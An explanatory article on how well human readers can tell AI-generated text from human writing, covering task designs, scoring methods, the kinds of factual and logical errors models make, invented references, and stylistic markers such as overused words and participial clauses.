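# Human detection of AI-generated text: what readers can notice and how they compare with machine detectors

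## What the task is and how success is counted

Human detection of AI-generated text means trying to tell, by reading alone, whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting a distribution over possible next words (or parts of words) and choosing one from it. Teachers face this task with essays and editors with submissions. Anyone who reads reviews or news online faces it too, even if they don't think about it. Programs that attempt the same judgement are called detectors.

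Since at least 2019, researchers have tested how well people detect AI-generated text, and their results range from chance to near-perfect accuracy. Much of that variation comes from differences in the readers and in the models that wrote the text, but some comes from differences in the task and in how success was counted. A figure such as "57% correct" means little unless the reader knows the task and the scoring method.

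### How a language model writes

A language model writes a text one word at a time. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) describes how the model uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for each word in its vocabulary. The model then draws one word from that distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. In symbols, y_t ~ P(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, X), where X is the prompt and y_t is the word at step t. If the text so far is "She put the kettle on the", the model might give "stove" 60%, "hob" 25% and "table" 5%, and spread the rest over thousands of other words.

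The rule for choosing each word also matters. Always taking the most probable word is fast but produces text with little variety. Top-k sampling draws from the k most probable words, which adds variety at some risk of incoherence. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest group of words whose combined probability reaches p, so the group is small when one word is nearly certain and larger when many are plausible.

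Nothing in this loop checks a sentence against the facts or the previous paragraph. The probabilities reflect a great deal of knowledge, so the output usually makes sense, but a word can be likely where it stands and still contradict something earlier. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a recipe that has the cook crack the eggs after whisking them. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a study of one overused rhetorical figure, points out that the model cannot take back a word, so everything afterwards has to follow from it. Such contradictions have become rarer as models have improved, and a model that works through intermediate steps before answering has some chance of avoiding them.

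The habits of style come mainly from a later stage of training. A model trained only to predict text (a "base model") will continue almost anything in almost any manner. Developers then train it further to give answers that people approve of. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, developers fit a reward model that predicts those ratings, and they then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, treats style as the most compelling way to understand what the method does. Raters tend to favour well-organised, clearly structured prose, according to *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), so the training encourages it.

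A slight preference among raters for certain words can become a model's house style, because training optimises for many thousands of their judgements. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had a base model and its further-trained version continue the same scientific abstracts, and listed the words that the further-trained version used much more often. They then showed people pairs of abstracts matched in content and length, one with many of the listed words and the other with few. Across 4,039 ratings, people preferred the one with more of them 52.4% of the time, a lean too slight to notice in a single comparison. The raters were stand-ins for the ones that companies hire, and the researchers discarded nearly half of the original 400, mostly for failing attention checks. The experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it operated in any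 particular commercial model.

Much of what marks generated text seems to come from this later stage. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with their further-trained versions by giving both the same human-written openings and keeping only continuations of similar length. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the continuations from the further-trained models and 9.2% of those from the base models. The result depends on what the detector has learned to look for. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports 97.33% accuracy on base-model text for a detector whose training data included such text, so base models also leave traces, though not the familiar ones. Later training isn't the only source of the style, since choosing each word by rules that favour likely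 ones also makes prose blander and less varied than a person's.

### Forms of the task

The simplest experiment gives a reader one text and asks for a label. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), raters judged whether each passage was "definitely" or "possibly" human-written or machine-generated. Half the passages were machine-generated. Raters from an online labour marketplace did badly, and more than 70% of their "definitely" votes were for "human". This points to a difficulty with single texts, because the answer depends on both how well the reader can tell the difference and how much suspicion the reader needs before saying "machine".

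An experimenter can remove that second influence by showing a reader two texts, saying that a model wrote exactly one of them, and asking which. Psychologists who study perception use this design for the same reason. *Two choices good, four choices better*, a study of depth vision in children, explains that yes/no answers depend on the subject's criterion for reporting a signal, while forced choices do not. A trusting reader and a suspicious one with equally good judgement will give different answers on single texts but should do equally well on pairs.

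Pairs seem to be easier to judge than single texts. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024) found that readers were right on 57% of single texts and 78% of side-by-side pairs. However, the single texts were general-interest and science passages, and the pairs were social media comments. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had tested readers on the same material both ways.

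A simple model can estimate how much of the gap the format could explain. Suppose the evidence of machine origin in each text follows one of two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for human texts and one for generated texts. Psychologists write d′ for the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. A reader with a well-placed threshold then gets a share Φ(d′/2) of single texts right and Φ(d′/√2) of pairs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Chein and colleagues measured an average d′ of 0.40 on single texts. That predicts about 58% on single texts, close to what they saw, and about 61% on pairs. To reach 78% on pairs, d′ would have to be nearly 1.1. On this model, most of the gap comes from the material, because comments were easier to tell apart than articles. The formula may underestimate accuracy on pairs that share a topic, because the reader can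 discount whatever the topic contributes to both texts.

Other paired results fit the smaller estimate better. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 native Czech speakers read pairs of passages, each about 100 words long, that continued the same original text. Readers who got no feedback during the task picked correctly 55.4% of the time.

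In another form of the task, the passage starts with a person's words and changes to a model's partway through. In the game that Dugan and colleagues built, players saw a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time, knew that a person had written the first sentence, and had to stop at the first one they thought a machine had written. They picked the exact sentence 23.4% of the time. That is well below 57%, but guessing would have produced only about 10%, since the human part was equally likely to end after any of the ten sentences. (In one case out of ten, a person had written the whole passage, and the right answer was that no sentence was generated.) When the passage did contain generated sentences, players stopped on one of them 72.3% of the time, so they often noticed the change late.

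The game also awarded five points for choosing the exact boundary sentence, one point fewer for each sentence after it, and none for choosing an earlier one. Some students worked out that they could earn points without reading by always choosing the last sentence, and the researchers had to filter out those rounds. Finding the exact boundary is the hardest of these tasks, but it is the closest to one common use of a model, in which a person writes an opening and asks for the rest.

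### Counting right answers

Three quantities describe a reader's performance on single texts. The true positive rate is the share of generated texts that the reader correctly calls generated. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the reader wrongly calls generated. Accuracy is the share of all the texts, of both kinds, that the reader labels correctly. When the pile holds equal numbers of each kind,

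accuracy = (true positive rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2.

The formula shows why 50% is the chance level for a balanced two-way task. If a reader ignores the text and says "generated" a fraction q of the time, both rates equal q, and accuracy is (q + 1 − q)/2, or one half. This is true for any q, so calling everything generated scores the same as tossing a coin. On pairs, a guesser is right half the time because one of the two options is correct. The 50% level doesn't apply when a set of single texts is unbalanced. If 98% of the texts are machine-generated, a reader can score 98% by saying "generated" every time.

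The table shows two cases with 30 human-written and 30 generated articles. The rates are averages that *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports for two groups of readers, so some counts are fractions.

| | Generated texts caught, of 30 | Human texts wrongly flagged, of 30 | Human texts cleared, of 30 | Right answers, of 60 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
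| True positive rate 56.7%, false positive rate 51.7% | 17 | 15.5 | 14.5 | 31.5 | 52.5% |
| True positive rate 92.7%, false positive rate 4.0% | 27.8 | 1.2 | 28.8 | 56.6 | 94.3% |

(The running text of the same paper gives false positive rates of 52.5% and 3.3%, which would move each accuracy by less than half a point.)

The readers labeled 56.7% of the generated texts as generated, but they also gave that label to 51.7% of the human texts. They answered "generated" a little over half the time for both kinds of text, and only the five-point difference between the rates reflects an ability to tell them apart. A single reader who scored 52.5% on 60 texts would give no evidence of skill, because someone tossing a coin gets between 23 and 37 right in about 95% of attempts.

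Accuracy alone can also hide which kind of error a reader makes. If half the texts are generated, a reader who catches half of those and never flags a human one is right 75% of the time, and so is a reader who catches every generated text but flags half the human ones. With student essays, the first reader misses half of the generated ones, and the second accuses half of the honest students.

Studies of detectors fix the false positive rate at a low value, often 1%, and report the true positive rate at that setting. They can do this because a detector produces a score, and users can adjust the cut-off. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that the same measurement is hard to carry out on people, who mostly give labels. Comparisons between people and software therefore have to look at both rates together.

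### Origin, truth and quality

Whether a machine wrote a text is a separate question from whether the text is true, since a model can paraphrase an accurate news story and a person can invent one. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) object in *Can Humans Tell?* that many experiments combine the two questions by having readers judge only whether a text is "real or fake". In their own study, readers used one slider running from machine to human and another from fake to legitimate. A false statement can still be a clue that a machine wrote the text, but people make false statements too.

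Judging which text is better is also a different task from judging which is human. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 516 college-educated general readers tended to choose the AI excerpt over the human one for writing quality, while 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human excerpts. Readers who assume that the better passage is the human one are therefore liable to be wrong, and many apparently do assume this. Among the Czech readers who got no feedback, Milička and colleagues found that the odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times higher when the reader had found the human passage easier to read. These readers seem to have taken ease of reading as a sign of a human author, which helped only when the human wrote more smoothly than the model.

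A text's origin is not always simply human or machine. Experiments usually take each passage, or each part of a passage, from a single source, but people who write with a model revise its sentences and ask it to revise theirs. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, find no consistent definition of generated text in the research, and *M4GT-Bench* (2024), a test set for detectors, acknowledges that with enough human intervention the result is better described as collaboration. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, state the problem precisely. One way to label a document is to call it generated once the share of its words written by a model reaches some threshold. A document with 40% machine-written words is then "generated" if the threshold is 30% and "human" if it is 50%.

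## Checking the sense: contradictions, false statements and failures of common sense

The most direct way to judge a text is to ask whether it makes sense. A text may contain semantic inconsistencies, where it contradicts itself, loses track of who or what it describes, or strays from its subject. It may also contain false statements about the world or logical errors, meaning steps that do not follow or claims that cannot be true given what the text has already said.

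The table gives a short example of each kind of error. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) contains fuller versions of all the examples except the last.

| What to look for | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | A shopping mall will furlough hundreds of staff but has no plans to limit anyone's hours. | A furlough limits hours. |
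| A lost person or object | Paul explains how she located colonies of honey bees. | The pronoun no longer fits the name. |
| Drift off the subject | An article on preferring dogs to children turns to how seldom Americans see a dentist. | Dentists have nothing to do with it. |
| Needless repetition | The family decluttered the house and got rid of the clutter. | The second half adds nothing. |
| Impossible quantity | An account with 500,000 followers loses about half of them, some 4,000. | Half would be 250,000. |
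| Failure of common sense | A customer has a dress stitched at a favourite spa. | Spas don't sew. |
| False fact | Justin Trudeau, the prime minister of Japan, halts all imports. | Trudeau led Canada. |
| Invented reference or quotation | A real researcher's name stands on an article that nobody published. | A search finds no such article. |

Readers can catch contradictions, unclear pronouns, drift and repetition from the text alone. Impossible quantities usually take only arithmetic to spot, though one example from Dou and colleagues converts £1,000 into $18,868, and noticing that error takes a rough idea of the exchange rate. Readers notice a false statement only if they know the correct fact, and they have to search for a reference to find out that it was invented.

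### A worked example: the file system with two servers

*Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026), which describes a detector that explains its verdicts, opens with a passage about NFS, the Network File System. NFS lets one computer, the client, use files stored on another, the server. According to the passage, NFS uses two servers, "with one acting as both the server and the other as the client".

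The passage uses the right vocabulary and the kind of phrases people write about NFS, and Creo and Ranganath remark that it might pass for human at first glance. A reader can find the contradiction by listing the things mentioned and how each is described. The passage calls two machines servers but then gives one of them the role of client, which leaves only one server.

The word "both" is a separate fault, because it should introduce two roles for one machine and the sentence gives only one. It seems to begin as "one acting as both the server and the client" and end as "one acting as the server and the other as the client". A program that writes one word at a time and cannot go back can easily make this mistake, because "the other" naturally follows "one" and "and", even though it doesn't fit with "both".

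Creo and Ranganath call this a clear contradiction and a signal of AI generation, and a model called BLOOMZ did write the passage. But engineers also use "server" for a type of hardware, so a charitable reader could take "two servers" to mean two machines in a rack, one of which is acting as a client. On that reading, the contradiction is only loose wording and a stray "both", which a tired person could also produce. The passage is good grounds for suspicion, but it isn't enough on its own to show that AI wrote it. A reader who doesn't know what a client is would see nothing wrong with the passage.

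### Ten kinds of error, counted

To find out how often such errors occur, Dou and colleagues built an annotation scheme called SCARECROW. They had models continue the opening sentences of news articles from January 2020 for a paragraph of 80 to 145 words and punctuation marks, and used the articles' real continuations for comparison. Ten crowd workers, who had all taken paid training and scored at least 90 out of 100 on a test, read each paragraph without knowing where it came from. For each problem they found, they marked the smallest stretch of text that contained it, chose one of ten labels, and explained the choice. The project collected 13,056 readings of 1,308 paragraphs, with 41,862 marked stretches.

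Five of the ten labels concern language: grammar and usage, redundancy, self-contradiction, "off-prompt" (unrelated to the opening sentence or at odds with it), and "incoherent", for text that breaks no other rule but is still confusing. Three concern facts: bad maths, commonsense errors, and "encyclopedic" errors, which a reader could correct using a reference work. The other two, "needs Google" and "technical jargon", mark places where the reader could not judge the text without help, rather than errors.

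The models differed mainly in size, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. GPT-2 Small has 117 million, GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Grover is the same size as GPT-2 XL but was trained on news. Encyclopedic, commonsense and incoherent errors became rarer with greater size and with training on news. Off-prompt errors, bad maths and grammar errors stopped becoming rarer by the time models reached GPT-3's size.

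GPT-2 Small contradicted itself less than most of the larger models. Dou and colleagues suggest that its paragraphs were so incoherent that they rarely made a point clear enough to contradict. GPT-2 Small also repeated words, while GPT-3 tended to rephrase one idea at length. This kind of repetition is harder to mark as an error because each rewording shifts the tone a little.

The rule for choosing words mattered as much as the model's size. When GPT-3 chose from a wider range of possible words, it strayed from the prompt more and repeated itself less, and a narrower range had the opposite effect. When it always chose the most probable word, readers marked more errors in its text than in GPT-2 XL's. When it followed the same rule with a penalty on words it had already used, they marked about as few as in the human articles. A reader therefore can't infer much about how advanced a model is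 from the errors in one text.

The total number of marks is also a poor guide to whether a person or a model wrote a text. Dividing the marks by the number of readings gives about 4.6 per reading for GPT-2 Small paragraphs, 3.0 for GPT-3 under the same settings, and 2.9 for the human articles. Many of the marks on the human articles were "needs Google" or "technical jargon". Both were most common there because news is full of names, dates and figures that readers can't confirm from memory.

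Many of the marked errors were not real. One of the researchers rechecked 160 of them, half from human articles and half from the GPT-3 setting that had matched the human error count. An estimated 48% of the errors marked in GPT-3's paragraphs were real, against 9% in the human ones. So GPT-3 made several times as many real mistakes, even though the workers had marked similar numbers of errors in both. People who look for errors in a well-written text will mark some, but most of those may not be real.

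Dou and colleagues also used the annotations to train a program based on the language model RoBERTa to find and label errors. They scored each judge, either the program or a worker, against the other workers' marks. In the table, precision is the share of a judge's marks that other workers also made, and recall is the share of the other workers' marks that the judge found.

| Error type | As models grew | One person: precision, recall | Trained program: precision, recall |
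|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | fell | 17%, 2% | 77%, 6% |
| Encyclopedic | fell | 22%, 3% | found none |
| Incoherent | fell | 69%, 15% | 59%, 34% |
| Off-prompt | levelled off | 88%, 31% | 67%, 29% |
| Bad maths | levelled off | 72%, 14% | found none |
| Grammar and usage | levelled off | 30%, 4% | 29%, 23% |
| Self-contradiction | mostly rose | 51%, 9% | 8%, 23% |
| Redundant | mostly rose | 88%, 35% | 23%, 82% |
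| Needs Google | highest in human text | 78%, 20% | 59%, 96% |
| Technical jargon | highest in human text | 61%, 12% | 18%, 74% |

People had higher precision than the program on every error type except commonsense errors. On a score that combines precision and recall, people did better on bad maths, encyclopedic errors, off-prompt text, redundancy and self-contradiction, and the program did better on the other five. People's recall was low. One worker found about a third of the redundancy that the other nine had marked, 9% of the self-contradictions, and 2% of the commonsense errors. Some of what that worker missed must have been false alarms by the other nine, but a lone reader clearly misses a lot.

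### Reasons players gave in the boundary game

In SCARECROW, workers marked errors in text but did not have to say who wrote it. In a game run by Dugan and colleagues, players stopped at a sentence they thought a machine had written and could also choose a reason. The generated text in the main experiment came mostly from versions of GPT-2. Players earned an average of 2.08 points per round out of a possible 5, compared with 1.31 for guessing.

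| Reason for stopping | Times chosen | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks common sense | 2,432 | 2.57 |
| Irrelevant | 4,259 | 2.53 |
| Contradicts an earlier sentence | 1,606 | 2.53 |
| Contradicts the player's knowledge | 1,411 | 2.26 |
| Confuses who or what it refers to | 542 | 2.25 |
| Repetition | 728 | 2.13 |
| Generic | 1,546 | 1.92 |
| Grammar | 1,539 | 1.78 |

The three most common reasons players gave were also the three most reliable, and all three concern sense. Grammar was the least reliable, probably partly because people also make grammatical mistakes and models make few. In the SCARECROW data, annotators marked more grammar errors in human articles than in paragraphs GPT-3 wrote at its best setting. Players may also have chosen grammar when they found no better reason, in which case its low score partly reflects how hard those rounds were.

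The reasons varied with the kind of text. In recipes, 26% of the reasons were failures of common sense, compared with 10% in both news and short stories. A recipe starts with a list of ingredients, so a player can check each later step against it and notice, for example, a step that adds cream when the list has none. "Irrelevant" was the most common reason in both stories (35%) and news (30%). "Generic" accounted for 15% of reasons in news, 8% in stories and 6% in recipes, but it scored low overall, so it was not a very useful judgement about news.

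Dugan and colleagues included 100 rounds that they expected to be trivial, in which the passage switched partway through to an unrelated news article. Players scored an average of 2.75, better than for any model's text but far below the maximum of 5. They must have lost some points by stopping before the switch, and others by reading a sentence or two past it to see whether the new subject would be explained.

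In a later round with GPT-3, the researchers found no significant difference between players' scores on its text and on GPT-2 XL's. They attributed this mainly to the game showing one sentence at a time, which gives players less context than someone reading the whole text. This is a reason to read a text to the end before looking for contradictions in it.

### Do people notice what detectors miss?

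Wu and colleagues state in their survey of detection methods that language models often make factual and commonsense errors, which detectors tend to overlook and people easily notice. If that were right, checking the sense would be best left to human readers. The survey cites *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* by Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2020), who studied a detector trained to separate GPT-2's product reviews from real Amazon reviews. They read 100 generated reviews that the detector had taken for human.

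They judged 73 of those fluent enough to confuse people as well. Ten contained factual errors, such as praise for Ben Affleck in a film he did not appear in. Seven had typing or grammar mistakes, four mentioned names with no connection to the product, three were incoherent, and two repeated themselves. One contradicted itself by describing a husband who both loves flavoured coffee and isn't a big fan of it. One defied common sense because the same audio player arrived from both Amazon and Walmart.

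This supports part of the claim, because the detector let through some reviews with mistakes that a person could see. But the researchers knew that a machine had written all 100 reviews, and they were looking for faults. They did not test whether shoppers would notice the mistakes, and someone who hasn't seen the film would miss the Affleck error. Almost three quarters of the reviews that got past the detector had no mistakes that a human reader could catch.

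Jawahar and colleagues do cite *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* for the view that people are good at noticing contradictions, but that experiment also dates from the GPT-2 period. Even for models of that age, "easily" is hard to defend, since individual workers in SCARECROW marked only 2% of the commonsense errors and 3% of the encyclopedic ones that their colleagues marked. The other half of the claim is also out of date, because Creo and Ranganath's detector can point to a contradiction such as the one about the two servers.

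A study with more recent models gives little reason to expect ordinary readers to do better. *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a January 2025 survey in which 390 Japanese adults each judged eight public comments on government policy, one written by a person and one by each of seven AI systems. The participants then described what they had looked for, and the researchers used software to sort the answers into four groups.

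Sixty-one people explained their judgements with little more than a feeling. Sixty-five went by wording and sentence endings, and 48 by logical structure, coherence and formality. The remaining 216 gave explanations that the researchers interpreted as recognising higher-order patterns. This last group was somewhat more accurate than the others but still near chance. The groups overlapped heavily, and the researchers call the sorting exploratory. Even the readers who attended to logic typically complained about unnatural conjunctions and stiff prose. A short comment from a 2024 model may not have contained a contradiction.

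### What newer models still get wrong

Recent work on measuring inconsistency has moved to longer texts, which makes sense because each new statement can contradict any earlier one. Ten statements form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so the chances for contradiction and the work of checking both grow much faster than the text.

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, studied plot holes, which are inconsistencies that break the logic or rules of a story's world. They inserted plot holes into human-written stories to test whether models could find them, then looked for plot holes in models' own writing. The rate of detected plot holes was at least 50% higher in the models' summaries than in the human originals, and at least twice as high in the models' own stories. These figures depend on how well the detection works, and a doubled rate can still be low, but they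 show that models still had this weakness in 2025.

*Lost in Stories* (2026) describes a test for longer fiction in which models write a story from a bare plot, continue a fragment or expand a short plot into a long one. Another step uses a model to search the stories for inconsistencies and sort them by type. This saves a great deal of reading but adds the searching model's own mistakes.

Invented references have received more attention, partly because they are easy to count. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises the work so far. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked for references on 42 topics and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. Many of the rest had errors in details such as the volume or page number. In GhostCite, a 2026 benchmark covering 13 models, 40 fields and 375,000 references, the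 rate of invented references still ranged from 14% to 95%, depending on the model.

Those rates come from asking models for references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) notes that studies had not established whether models produce references unasked. Rates in real papers are much lower, though rising. An audit of 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences found invented references in 0.28% of the 2024 papers and 2.59% of the 2025 papers.

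*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) gives a higher figure for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, where investigators found that 60 of 300 sampled submissions contained at least one AI hallucination (something a model made up). The two figures are not directly comparable, because the ICLR figure covers submissions, including any later rejected, while the other covers published papers.

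Expert readers don't reliably catch invented references. GPTZero, which sells a detector, scanned ICLR submissions and found 50 with invented references that the peer reviewers had not flagged. These references are correctly formatted, fit their context and often name real authors, so readers can't identify them by reading alone.

### A procedure for checking

Most of the errors above become easier to see when the reader stops following the prose and starts making lists.

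1. Read the whole text once. Then write down each person, organisation, place and object, with everything the text says about it. Two entries that cannot both be true are a contradiction, as with the server that is also the client.
2. Put the dates in order. One SCARECROW example has a heatwave in 2021 causing damage in 2017.
3. Redo the sums. Check that parts add up to wholes, that percentages match the counts, and that conversions are roughly right.
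4. Find the claims that one thing caused another, and ask whether the cause came first and could have had that effect.
5. Compare the last paragraph with the first, and ask whether the text is still about the same thing.
6. Look up the references, the quotations and any fact on which the argument depends.

An apparent contradiction may not be a real one, so it needs a second look. The summary of the conference audit describes a rise from 0.28% to 2.59% as more than tenfold, although the share of affected papers grew just over ninefold. The wording is loose, but the claim can be true if it refers to the number of affected papers. The audit found 295 in total, and the percentages imply about 20 in 2024 and 275 in 2025, a more than thirteenfold increase. The number grew faster than the share because the conferences published more papers in 2025.

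*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes between a model citing a paper that does not exist and citing a real one with the wrong authors, year, title or venue. People often make the second kind of mistake too, usually by copying badly. An analysis of 100 invented references in papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference found that 66 were complete fabrications and that every one had several details wrong. A single wrong digit in a year is therefore weak evidence of AI use, while a title that no search can find, listed under plausible authors, is much stronger evidence.

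Links are weak evidence of whether a reference is real. In one early study, 18% of the invented references had a hyperlink, compared with only 5% of the real ones. A dead link does not prove that a reference is invented, since in a 2024 comparison only 16% to 20% of the real references that models gave had a correct DOI, the permanent identifier of an article. Readers should search for the title and find the article itself. Finding another paper that cites the same title is not enough, because its reference may be invented too. To check a quotation, readers should look for the words in the original speech, interview or book, and ask the author about any quotation that appears nowhere else.

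An invented reference probably means that the writer used a model somewhere, since few people make up a whole article by accident. But the writer may have asked the model only for the bibliography and written every sentence of the essay themselves.

### Limits of checking the sense

Checking takes time. The SCARECROW workers spent a median of three and a half minutes per paragraph, and they were told not to look up facts that needed a search. At that pace, a 1,500-word essay would take most of an hour even without checking its references, so a teacher with thirty essays will not do this for all of them.

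Readers also need knowledge to check the sense of a text, especially on subjects they know little about. GPT-3's paragraphs on technology and health drew more error marks than those on style and art, and those are the subjects on which lay readers are most likely to trust a confidently worded claim. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) suggests that analytical skill also helps readers spot inconsistencies and flaws in logic. Dou and colleagues had the impression that larger models' errors were harder to describe, and possibly harder to find.

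Human writers also contradict themselves. The survey by Wu and colleagues first describes generated text as often better organised and more logical than human writing, with the occasional nonsensical detail, and later as often inconsistent and illogical. The two passages draw on different studies, and nobody seems to have reconciled them. Long texts that combine many sources are prone to such contradictions whether a person or a machine writes them, so a contradiction between distant sections is weaker evidence that a machine wrote the text than one within a sentence.

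The absence of errors is almost no evidence of whether a person or a model wrote a text. Careful people and current models both write texts without errors, and anyone who uses a model can remove its mistakes before passing the text on. Some texts may also be too short to contain a mistake. One of the generated reviews that Jawahar and colleagues' detector failed to detect was four words praising a sweeper.

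## Reading the style: word choice, sentence patterns and formatting

A text without mistakes can still read as machine-written. Language models tend to use certain words, sentence patterns and formatting, and a reader who knows these patterns can look for them even in a text on an unfamiliar subject. They are easy to find but also easy to misuse as evidence, because models learned all of them from people.

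Editors in Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup have collected examples in *Signs of AI writing*, a guide to spotting generated text in the encyclopedia. One example describes the founding of the Statistical Institute of Catalonia in 1989 as "marking a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". The only fact there is the year. The rest is a comment, added to the end of the sentence with an "-ing" verb, that would fit the founding of almost any institute. Models also overuse the word "pivotal".

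Sentence patterns are another sign. Models often write "it's not just X, it's Y" or "not only X but also Y", which corrects a misunderstanding that the reader probably never had. The editors call this negative parallelism. Models also tend to list things in threes and to write sentences of similar length, while people are more likely to mix long and very short ones. Their grammar is usually flawless, and their articles often end with a cheerful summary. If the formatting survives, readers may also see headings with the main words capitalized and list items that start with a bold label and a colon.

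### What experienced readers noticed

Russell and colleagues asked their readers to write a paragraph explaining each verdict. Five of the readers often used language models for writing, and their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles. The researchers listed categories of clues, checked GPT-4o's labels against their own on a small sample, and then had it sort the five readers' 1,500 explanations into the categories.

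| Clue | Share of explanations | Taken as a sign of a model | Taken as a sign of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Favourite words, repeated or needlessly complex | Unexpected words, such as "chunky" and "musky" for food |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only … but also", lists of exactly three | Varied length, short choppy sentences |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | No errors, few dashes or ellipses | Small errors, dashes, brackets |
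| Originality | 23.7% | Safe and without humour | Fresh comparisons |
| Quotes | 22.3% | Every speaker sounds alike | Short snippets worked into the text |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Over-explains | Simple wording that flows |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one explanation can mention several clues. They cover both human and generated articles, and both right and wrong verdicts, so they show which clues readers mentioned, not how well each clue worked.

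The mix changed with how the researchers produced the articles. The next table covers only generated articles that a reader correctly identified, including some by o1-Pro, an OpenAI reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before answering.

| Source of the article | Explanations that mention vocabulary |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o, after a sentence-by-sentence paraphrase | 88% |
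| o1-Pro | 57.1% |
| o1-Pro, with instructions to sound human | 42.3% |

Paraphrasing, which is meant to hide a text's origin, made vocabulary a more common clue. This is probably because GPT-4o also did the paraphrasing, so its typical word choices influenced each sentence twice.

For the last row, the researchers compiled their readers' clues into a guide and told o1-Pro to avoid everything in it. Readers then cited vocabulary less often, but it remained a clue, partly because some of the replacement words were odd. One reader picked out a description of wheat that "stores" a lineage. o1-Pro also still gave people titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than human journalists do.

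With o1-Pro, the readers also began to look harder for signs of a human writer. For example, they pointed out that journalists repeat the word "says", while models use more descriptive verbs such as "notes" and "explains".

### Counting words and constructions

Readers can be wrong about what they are reacting to, so counts that involve no human judges are useful. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues had six models each continue 500-word passages by people for another 500 words. They counted 66 grammatical and rhetorical features in the human and generated texts, using a list by the linguist Douglas Biber.

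The models with later training used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate. These are the "-ing" clauses in a sentence such as GPT-4o's "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." They used nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives (such as "destruction" from "destroy"), at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. Some features were rarer than in human text. GPT-4o used the passive without an agent, as in "the window was broken", half as often as people did, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*

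The gaps were far larger for single words. Reinhart told the public broadcaster WHYY, in *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, that ChatGPT used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "palpable" 95 times as often. One sentence in the data was "The camaraderie is palpable." The ratios are large partly because people seldom use either word, so most generated texts will contain neither.

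*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) reports that a program trained on these features together identified the source of a text, out of the six models and a human category, 66% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

Generated text also tends to repeat sentence patterns and phrases. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text* (2025) summarises work by Shaib and colleagues, who reduced sentences to strings of parts of speech and found that models reuse the same strings more than people do. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counts "one of the most" 2,787 times in a large collection of generated text and 870 times in the human collection.

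Reinhart and colleagues also found evidence that later training contributes to the style. They compared the base model of Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, with the version trained further to follow instructions. The further-trained version wrote less like humans, and its peculiarities resembled those of GPT-4o. This fits Juzek and Ward's finding that raters slightly prefer text containing the words that further-trained models overuse. Their result extends the effect from words to grammar, although it doesn't show which part of the later training is responsible. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same comparison on GPT-4o because the company has not released a base version.

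The style does not change much with the subject. In notes on the study, *LLM style*, Reinhart writes that the models favoured a dense, academic style even when they were continuing fiction or television scripts. Light editing by a model also introduces this style. Even when models made only minimal edits to essays, they raised the number of adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026). People revising essays typically changed the use of any part of speech by less than 5%. A person who asks a model only to tidy an essay may therefore get back one that looks AI-generated.

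### Excess words in medical abstracts

Those comparisons all use text that researchers asked models to write, and real users may ask for something else. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, avoided this problem by studying 15.1 million published abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. For each word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained it, then extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict the share for 2024.

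If p is the actual share and q the predicted one, the ratio p/q picks out rare words that became much more common, such as "delves" (28), "underscores" (13.8) and "showcasing" (10.7). The gap p − q picks out common words that became somewhat more common, such as "potential" (5.2 percentage points) and "crucial" (3.7 points).

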